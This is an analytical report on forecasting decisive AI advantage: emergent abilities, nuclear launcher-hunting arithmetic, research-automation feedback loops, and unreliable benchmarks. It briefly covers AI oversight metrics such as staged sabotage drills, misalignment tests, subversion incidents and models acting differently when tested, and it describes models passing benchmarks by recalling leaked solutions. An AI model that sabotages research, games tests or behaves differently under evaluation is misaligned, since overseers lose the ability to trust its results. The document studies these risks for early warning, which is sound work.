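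*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a pass mark has the same effect, because the recorded result changes abruptly from fail to pass while the underlying score rises gradually. The book adds that averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold. It treats a claim of emergence as stronger when the jump still appears with different metrics, question sets and prompts, and when researchers can identify the mechanism inside the model that causes it.

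Some jumps remain even when the metric changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a particular value, and they wrote that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models have at lower loss but not at higher loss.

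In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models with identical designs that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number used to start training. They asked the models to add numbers longer than those they had practised on, then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The models still fell into two separate groups, so the scoring rule alone had not created the divide.

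Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump in ability, and anyone who reports a jump should check for this. But they did not show that scoring rules explain every jump. There is also no dependable substitute for the misleading scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that two models can predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they can do on material unlike their training data.

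A jump that comes only from the scoring rule can still matter for strategy. A bank transfer does not reach the right account if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. When the outcome is all-or-nothing like this, the strict score measures what the user cares about, and the smooth score measures how close the user is to getting it. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps does not control the network, although he may have stolen something useful on the way.

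In much of the economy, customers pay for partial success. A draft contract that is 90% right saves a lawyer time, because she can correct the rest. Commercial revenue from AI can therefore grow smoothly for years while uses that require complete success remain impossible, and the revenue trend need not change when those uses become possible.

Schaeffer's argument is encouraging for early warning, because if the underlying quantity improves smoothly, an analyst can track it and calculate when the strict score will rise sharply. But the calculation is sensitive to small errors. Even if she has a good estimate of a model's success rate per step, such as 95% give or take three points, her forecast of its chance of completing a 32-step chain runs from 7% to 52%. She could tell a minister that the danger is getting closer, but not whether it has already arrived.

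### Finding the last launchers

The most important threshold for a decisive strategic advantage is the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. An attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power must find its hidden missile launchers, and finding only some of them is worth very little. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk the destruction of even one major American city. On that view, a single surviving missile may be enough to deter an attack. In a 1990 joint statement, American and Soviet negotiators gave priority to "highly survivable systems" to remove the incentive to strike first.

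Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with the same probability, independently of the rest.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who goes from being able to destroy 50% of the other side's launchers to 90% has made great technical progress, but the other side's deterrent still works. Nearly all the strategic change comes between 95% and 99.9%. With missile defence, the change would come at a lower percentage. If the attacker could shoot down four out of five surviving missiles, destroying 95% of the launchers would give it the same 37% chance of escaping retaliation as destroying 99% without missile defence.

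The example makes the attack look easier than it would be, because the defender does nothing. Countermeasures such as decoys, jamming and more frequent movement might push the attacker's success rate from 99% back to 95%, which would cut its chance of a clean strike from 37% to below 1%. The threshold is therefore relative to the defender's countermeasures, and the attacker's position could get worse even as its sensors improved, if the defender's ability to hide improved faster.

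Adding redundancy takes longer but is equally effective. If the country has 200 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. If the country keeps 100 launchers but also has missiles on submarines, and the attacker has a 50% chance of destroying all of those, the attacker's chance of destroying everything falls from 37% to about 18%.

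The attacker also has to trust a system that it cannot test against the real target. It could practise on its own launchers, but its rival's crews may behave differently, and a full rehearsal would be an act of war. If its engineers can say only that the success rate against each launcher is between 97% and 99.9%, the chance of total success is between 5% and 90%. A leader would have to be reckless to order a strike with that much uncertainty.

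The assumption that failures are independent is as doubtful here as it was in the network attack. An average success rate of 99% might describe a system that misses launchers independently, one in a hundred on average. It might also describe a system that finds every launcher 99 times out of 100 and fails completely the other time, perhaps because the defender has found a way to blind it. The attacker's chance of a clean strike is 37% with the first system and 99% with the second, but the second carries a 1% risk of facing the entire arsenal.

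These objections are strong if the attacker's technology improves slowly but weaker if it improves fast, because decoys, launchers and submarines take time to build. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker starts with an independent 5% chance of missing each one. If that chance halves every year, the probability of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6% to 53% in three years, which gives the defender some time to respond. If it halves every two months, perhaps because AI has sped up the research behind the technology, the same change takes six months. Katzke and Futerman make this kind of rapid leap a condition of decisive advantage.

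Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities instead of only extrapolating trends. That would help with a sudden break, such as a model that learns the one step on which all its predecessors failed, but not in the launcher example, where the share of missed launchers halves on schedule throughout. To give warning there, an analyst would need to know how many launchers the attacker still misses, which the attacker will keep secret, and roughly how low that number must fall before the attacker would risk a strike.

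## Automation of AI research as a warning sign

A system for finding missile launchers could stay ahead of the defender's countermeasures if AI had greatly sped up the research behind it. The first place to look for such a speed-up is inside AI companies, which already use their models to build the next ones. *AI research automation* is the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do. Sarma and colleagues consider the effect of this automation on the speed of research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. A leading indicator changes before the event it warns of.

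Automation matters because a better AI system could help researchers find the next improvement sooner, and the resulting system could help them even more. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good concluded that a machine more intelligent than any person would design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that this does not necessarily follow, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the systems' ability to find them.

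### The threshold in the feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. Let *C* be the company's total research to date, and let *r* be the number of doublings of software efficiency that it gains each time *C* doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to *C* to the power *r*, and so is the amount of research per month:

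d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^*r*

Dividing both sides by *C* gives the growth rate of research, *k* × *C*^(*r* − 1). As *C* grows, this rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

The same rule follows from counting doublings. Each doubling of *C* takes twice as much research as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, during each doubling, so the systems finish the next one in 13% less time. With *r* = 0.8, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.74, and the next doubling takes 15% longer. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next five take the times shown below.

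| Doubling of total research | Months if *r* = 1.2 | Months if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| Sixth | 6.0 | 24.0 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more general form of this equation, which also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and for ideas getting harder to find at different rates. The table sets the exponents for both to 1. Taken literally, the column for *r* = 1.2 fits infinitely many doublings into 93 months. No real process can do that, so something would eventually have to lower *r*.

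The six doublings take 52 months in one column and 105 in the other, but the early entries are close together. Suppose an analyst measures the length of each doubling with a typical error of two and a half months. If she measures the second doubling at 12 months, that result is only about 1.1 times as probable with *r* = 1.2 as with *r* = 0.8. Even a measurement of exactly 10.4 months would be only 2.4 times as probable. A measurement of 9.1 months for the third doubling would be nearly 40 times as probable, which would settle the matter. By then almost 32 months would have passed, and the sixth doubling would end 21 months later.

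A real analyst would find it harder to tell whether *r* exceeds 1, because the number of chips isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and growth like that can speed up research even if *r* is 0.8. AI also does only part of the research at first. Progress gets a boost as AI's share rises, but the boost ends when people have no more research tasks to hand over. An early acceleration is therefore weak evidence that *r* exceeds 1.

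### Estimates of *r*

Economists estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives *r* = 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

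| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

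Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. The main difficulty is estimating efficiency, on which Tadepalli's sources differ by a factor of more than ten. One source infers it from the falling price of running openly available models, which would make *r* about 1.4 when combined with his figure for staff. Another counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale of training, which would make *r* about 0.1. He pools these with two other estimates. He also warns that his figures come from different periods. Staff growth is measured largely since late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

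In Tadepalli's model, efficiency alone is not enough to accelerate progress. If people must still do some of the research tasks, those tasks eventually limit progress, however efficiently AI does the rest. The share of tasks that AI can do must therefore also rise fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a second ratio for this, based partly on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. This ratio is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Progress accelerates only if both ratios exceed 1, which happened in 49% of his 200,000 simulations. He says that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too poor to estimate that probability.

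In the simulations, the rate of efficiency growth is the most useful input to measure. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none ended in self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

Compute could stop the loop even if both ratios were high. Tadepalli counts the chips that run the AI researchers but not the chips they would need for experiments. Suppose a result takes a week of thinking and programming and then a week of computation. AI that does the first part ten times as fast shortens the work from 14 days to 7.7, but even faster AI could not shorten it below seven unless it also found a way to use smaller experiments. Researchers do not know how much smaller the experiments could be. Whitfill and Wu tried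 to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute, and their results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues add shortages of data and of human judgement to the list of possible bottlenecks. They also describe "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. This would happen if AI were good mainly at improvements that have a limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. An outsider would have trouble telling a spurt from a lasting acceleration while it was happening.

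Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. In September 2026 they therefore judged the feedback "not currently strong enough", though it seemed to be getting stronger. The calculation is rough, as they acknowledge, and an error of a few percentage points in the 9% figure would change the answer.

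### Fourteen measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments or outside researchers could track. Some measure what AI could do in research, while others measure how people already use it or the results of that use. Four mainly concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the work.

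| Metric | What it records | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Leads |
| 2. Controlled comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Leads |
| 3. Oversight drills | Share of staged sabotage by AI that company checks catch | Concerns oversight |
| 4. Misalignment tests | AI's tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Concerns oversight |
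| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Lags |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | Moves with automation |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Moves with automation |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Moves with automation |
| 9. Defects | Errors in AI's research output, and when people found them | Concerns oversight; lags |
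| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Concerns oversight; lags |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Lags |
| 12. Use of compute | How a company divides chips among research activities | Moves with automation |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Lags |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Leads slightly |

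Chan and colleagues call the first two metrics leading indicators. A model can score well on research tests before anyone relies on it for research. But such tests leave out ambiguous goals and coordination between projects, so rising scores show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the metrics, including test scores, as lagging. Both descriptions can be right, because a test score comes before a company automates its research but after it has trained the model.

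Permission lists are a slightly leading indicator because a company normally has to authorise AI before it acts alone. Compute efficiency is a lagging indicator because it measures improvements researchers have already made, but it is the metric closest to *r* and to the measurement Tadepalli wants most.

The number of researchers a company employs can be a misleading measure of how much AI research it has automated. Researchers may become more valuable as AI takes over other tasks, because they do the steps it cannot. Chan and colleagues expect that companies might keep hiring while any such steps remain. If so, research staff would shrink only very late in the process, so a growing staff would not be reassuring.

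Surveys are an easy but unreliable way to measure how much AI helps workers. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI changed the value of their work, and published the results in May. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

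Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that research could become substantially faster well before it was fully automated, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

### The companies' own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far on the automation of AI research. It divided the building of its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and had its own model, Claude, rate how much of each task AI did. According to the website Globaia, the share that Claude "leads" rose every month, from 1% in March to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and then 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves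 the result. AI fully automated none of the work.

The ratings seem fairly consistent. They matched staff members' ratings exactly in 59% of cases and came within one level in 97%, whereas two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Which level of AI involvement counts towards the 50% trigger that Sarma and colleagues proposed makes a much bigger difference. Bodkin and colleagues note that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. If collaboration counts, the share had already reached the trigger by August. If only work that AI leads counts, the share would reach it around January 2027, assuming it keeps rising by five points a month.

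The share of work Claude does also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 35% faster. Help with the remaining tasks would increase that speedup, and waiting for people would reduce it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

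OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research division was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But an agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person would, so the ratio measures how much the agents are used and is only weak evidence of how much they produce.

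Other figures from OpenAI show how much the agents still depend on people. Of the tasks agents successfully completed that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Each experimenter ran more experiments than ever, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, though probably by less than these figures might suggest. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

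Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not comparable, although both draw on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogued the tasks of AI research partly to give developers a common vocabulary. Anthropic used Epoch's scale to rate its own list of tasks, while OpenAI used Epoch's categories to sort the text its agents produced.

### The faster pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from a METR team that worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models gained about 15 points a year before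 October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in a later card. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration.

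METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty. AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which METR could check using internal records. Todd did not have such records when he suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an earlier jump in test results might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable rise in training compute.

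METR points out weaknesses in this finding. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate improvement on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

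Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is hard to know exactly how much. A rule requiring companies to disclose such figures would face the same objection.

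METR's result is compatible with the earlier calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They asked whether progress would keep accelerating with no added staff or compute, whereas Anthropic had more of both. AI could double the pace of research once without making each later doubling faster. Cunningham, who led the earlier paper, is also one of the four researchers who wrote the METR report.

Nobody can yet tell whether this happened. Norman, Landes and Waterman note in an article in Scheme, summarised by Globaia, that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. If the present pace continues, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If the loop is real, it will equal four to five years, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The two cases differ like the two columns in the table of doublings, and the evidence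 so far covers only the first few rows. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says more generally that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

The acceleration surprised even forecasters who expected one. In August 2026 the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. In November all six of its forecasters said they expected that at some point in 2027 an AI would be able to do all of a company's research coding and match the judgement of its best people. By then Anthropic had been progressing at the faster rate for about a year. Some of the delay in recognising the change was unavoidable, because a new trend takes months to distinguish from noise, but the public also could not test the models that showed it most clearly.

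### From faster research to a decisive lead

Partial automation alone does little to distinguish the two cases. Claude's 26% is in line with what both camps expected in their joint statement, but a doubled pace is harder to reconcile with the modest speed-up they forecast. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. This somewhat favours the decisive-advantage case.

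But an acceleration produces a decisive lead only if one developer pulls away from the rest. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. At 15 points a year on the index, that is a gap of about 4 points, and at 29 points a year it is about 7. The leader's advantage in capability would nearly double with no change in its lead in time. If rivals used the same kind of AI to cut that lead to six weeks, the gap would be back to about 4 points. The AI Futures forecasters think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher and follow within a few months.

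Anthropic's acceleration may partly reflect catching up with other companies. When METR added those companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations. Other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low. Or Anthropic may have trailed the leaders in 2025, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth and mean that some of the faster pace came from closing the gap.

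The gains may also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a future in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, while progress in other practical work lags because good data are scarce. Finding mobile missile launchers depends on sensors and on how well the enemy hides them, and an AI system has no automatic way to check that it has found them all. Anthropic's index could therefore keep climbing at 29 points a year, or faster, even if nobody gains the power to disarm a rival.

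## Benchmarks that stop measuring

Anthropic's index, like most measures of AI progress, combines results from benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to many models and score in the same way. Outsiders can follow public benchmark scores without seeing a company's records, so these scores are often their first sign of a new ability. But benchmarks become less useful as the best models approach a perfect score, and they can also fail long before that.

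### How a ceiling hides differences

Suppose all the problems in a test are equally hard, and each new model has ten times its predecessor's odds of solving any one of them. If the first model's odds are 1 to 10, it scores 9%. The next four models score 50%, 91%, 99% and 99.9%. Every improvement in the odds is equally large, but the first adds 41 points to the score and the last adds less than one.

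On a test of 41 problems, a model that scores 99% on average would get everything right about two-thirds of the time, and one that scores 99.9% would do so 96% of the time. A perfect score is therefore only 1.4 times as probable from the stronger model, a likelihood ratio that would barely change a forecast. If the weaker model were a commercial product that rivals could soon copy, and the stronger one could do the research that leads to a decisive advantage, a perfect score would hardly help an analyst tell them apart.

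A test on which every model scores close to zero is equally uninformative. A benchmark therefore measures progress only while the best models score in the middle of its range, and recent models have passed through that range quickly.

### Two short-lived benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. When Epoch announced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 or 6% of the problems; Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 6.25%, or three out of 48. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 97.6% in September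 2026, 14 months after the benchmark was announced.

Part of that rise may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revision in June 2026 that corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong answers in the key, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version. But the revised test also left little room for higher scores. Epoch normally scores models on the 41 problems it keeps private, so Astra's 97.6% means it missed one. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, had already scored 87.8%.

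ARC-AGI-3 had an even shorter useful life. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. The games were too hard to measure anything at the launch in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.50%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard set-up in September, about six months after the launch.

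Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Saturation alone is weak evidence of which case is unfolding, since both camps in the Asterisk statement expected it. The speed of these two rises is somewhat more informative because it suggests fast progress, but fast progress in mathematics and puzzle games could also occur in the diffusion case.

### Faulty problems and remembered answers

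SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, stopped measuring advances in AI coding ability while the best score was still near 80%. That score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have reflected either slowing AI progress or flaws in the test. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the automatic check required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used another name.

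About 82 of the tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass them and all the other tasks were sound, the true maximum was about 84%. The best model would then have been three points below the maximum, though it seemed to have 19 points left to gain.

Some models passed flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. This is *contamination*, meaning that a model has seen the problems or their solutions during training. The auditors had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number.

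Overly strict checks make a model look weaker than it is, which can lead to a missed warning. Contamination makes it look stronger than it is, which can cause a false alarm. When both are present, an analyst cannot be sure whether the score is too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If both figures are right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had such weak checks that incomplete work passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test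 because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI's models compete on these tests, so the company has an interest in which tests people trust. But Epoch AI found just as many faults in its own benchmark. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the June revision addressed errors in 42%. When GPT-5 was a leading model, Epoch AI had estimated that even repeated runs of all the models it had tested would solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers in the key.

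### The software around the model

A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes each problem to the model and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep notes but discards its private reasoning after every move. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% with the latter.

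OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company used a harness that retained reasoning and summarised old material.

Comparisons between models can be badly misleading if the harnesses differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

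ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies and thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should solve the games in it. The higher score is more useful for early warning because a model's owner would use the best software available. An analyst who saw only the standard result would have thought that more than a third of the test remained unsolved, when Astra could already solve nearly all of it. A better harness can also make an existing model more capable without a new release that outsiders would notice.

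The result also surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test. It had about 500 members of the public play the games and expected AI to need more actions than these players, even when it won. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the model a step change but did not claim that it had human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

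Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a valid score may not show what they would do in ordinary use.

### Many tests on one scale

The main reply to the problem of saturation is that researchers can link many benchmarks together, so that harder tests take over as easier ones fill up. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a statistical model. It assigns each AI model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability:

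expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. Two models can be compared even if they didn't take the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took. Epoch sets GPT-5's capability at 150 to fix the scale.

Suppose there are two tests with difficulties of 140 and 160, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Capability | Easier test | Harder test |
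|---|---|---|
| 135 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 165 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 180 | 99.97% | 98.2% |

The harder test can still measure the improvement from 150 to 165, which the easier one barely detects. But a model at 190 would score 99.8% on the harder test, only 1.6 percentage points more than a model at 180. The combined scale also has a ceiling, which rises only when someone adds harder tests.

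*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks used. The resulting estimate was 7.2 hours, with a range from 13 minutes to no upper limit. METR's measurements of task length have a similar ceiling.

Epoch's index has so far avoided this problem, and its values for leading models have risen fairly steadily.

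| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. This is good evidence that progress sped up and then continued without a pause. No single benchmark could have covered the whole period.

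The index is less useful for detecting a sudden change. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9, or about three points either way. If the pace doubled from 15 points a year to 30, the index would take more than two months to rise three points above its old trend. An analyst would need longer than that to be confident, since a new leading model may appear only every month or two.

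An average can also hide a jump in one ability. Astra's score of 167 was close to the existing trend, but ARC Prize called the model a step change, and it was among the first to solve AISI's hardest cyber range.

The index's units don't correspond to anything outside the tests. Both the index and Anthropic's version of it could rise steadily whether or not any model gained a decisive military ability. To know whether a model with a given score provides a military advantage, an analyst would have to test it on the military task itself.

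The choice of tests also affects how the same models rank. OpenAI quoted one edition of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in which Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) was using a newer edition with a different mix of tests, in which Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and led Sol by six points.

### Secret and renewed tests

Secrecy protects a test against contamination. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Epoch AI does not consider the difference statistically significant, and contamination would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see. This is reassuring, though 20 problems are too few to rule out a small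 advantage from access. A secret test can also saturate as fast as a public one.

Renewing a benchmark helps with both problems. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, but both might have learned about the older vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI therefore built a version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, so the drop from 100% does not measure contamination. But the new version leaves room for improvement and separates the models much better. Astra's odds of success on it were about 11 times Sol's. This ratio can't be calculated for the original test because Astra made no mistakes on it.

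Sarma and colleagues recommend more benchmarks that change, including tests with new questions every month and tests that generate their problems during the evaluation. They want organisations outside the leading laboratories to run them. Scores on each new version can't be compared with past scores unless someone also runs older models on it, which adds to the cost. Writing the problems also gets harder as models overtake the experts who write them.

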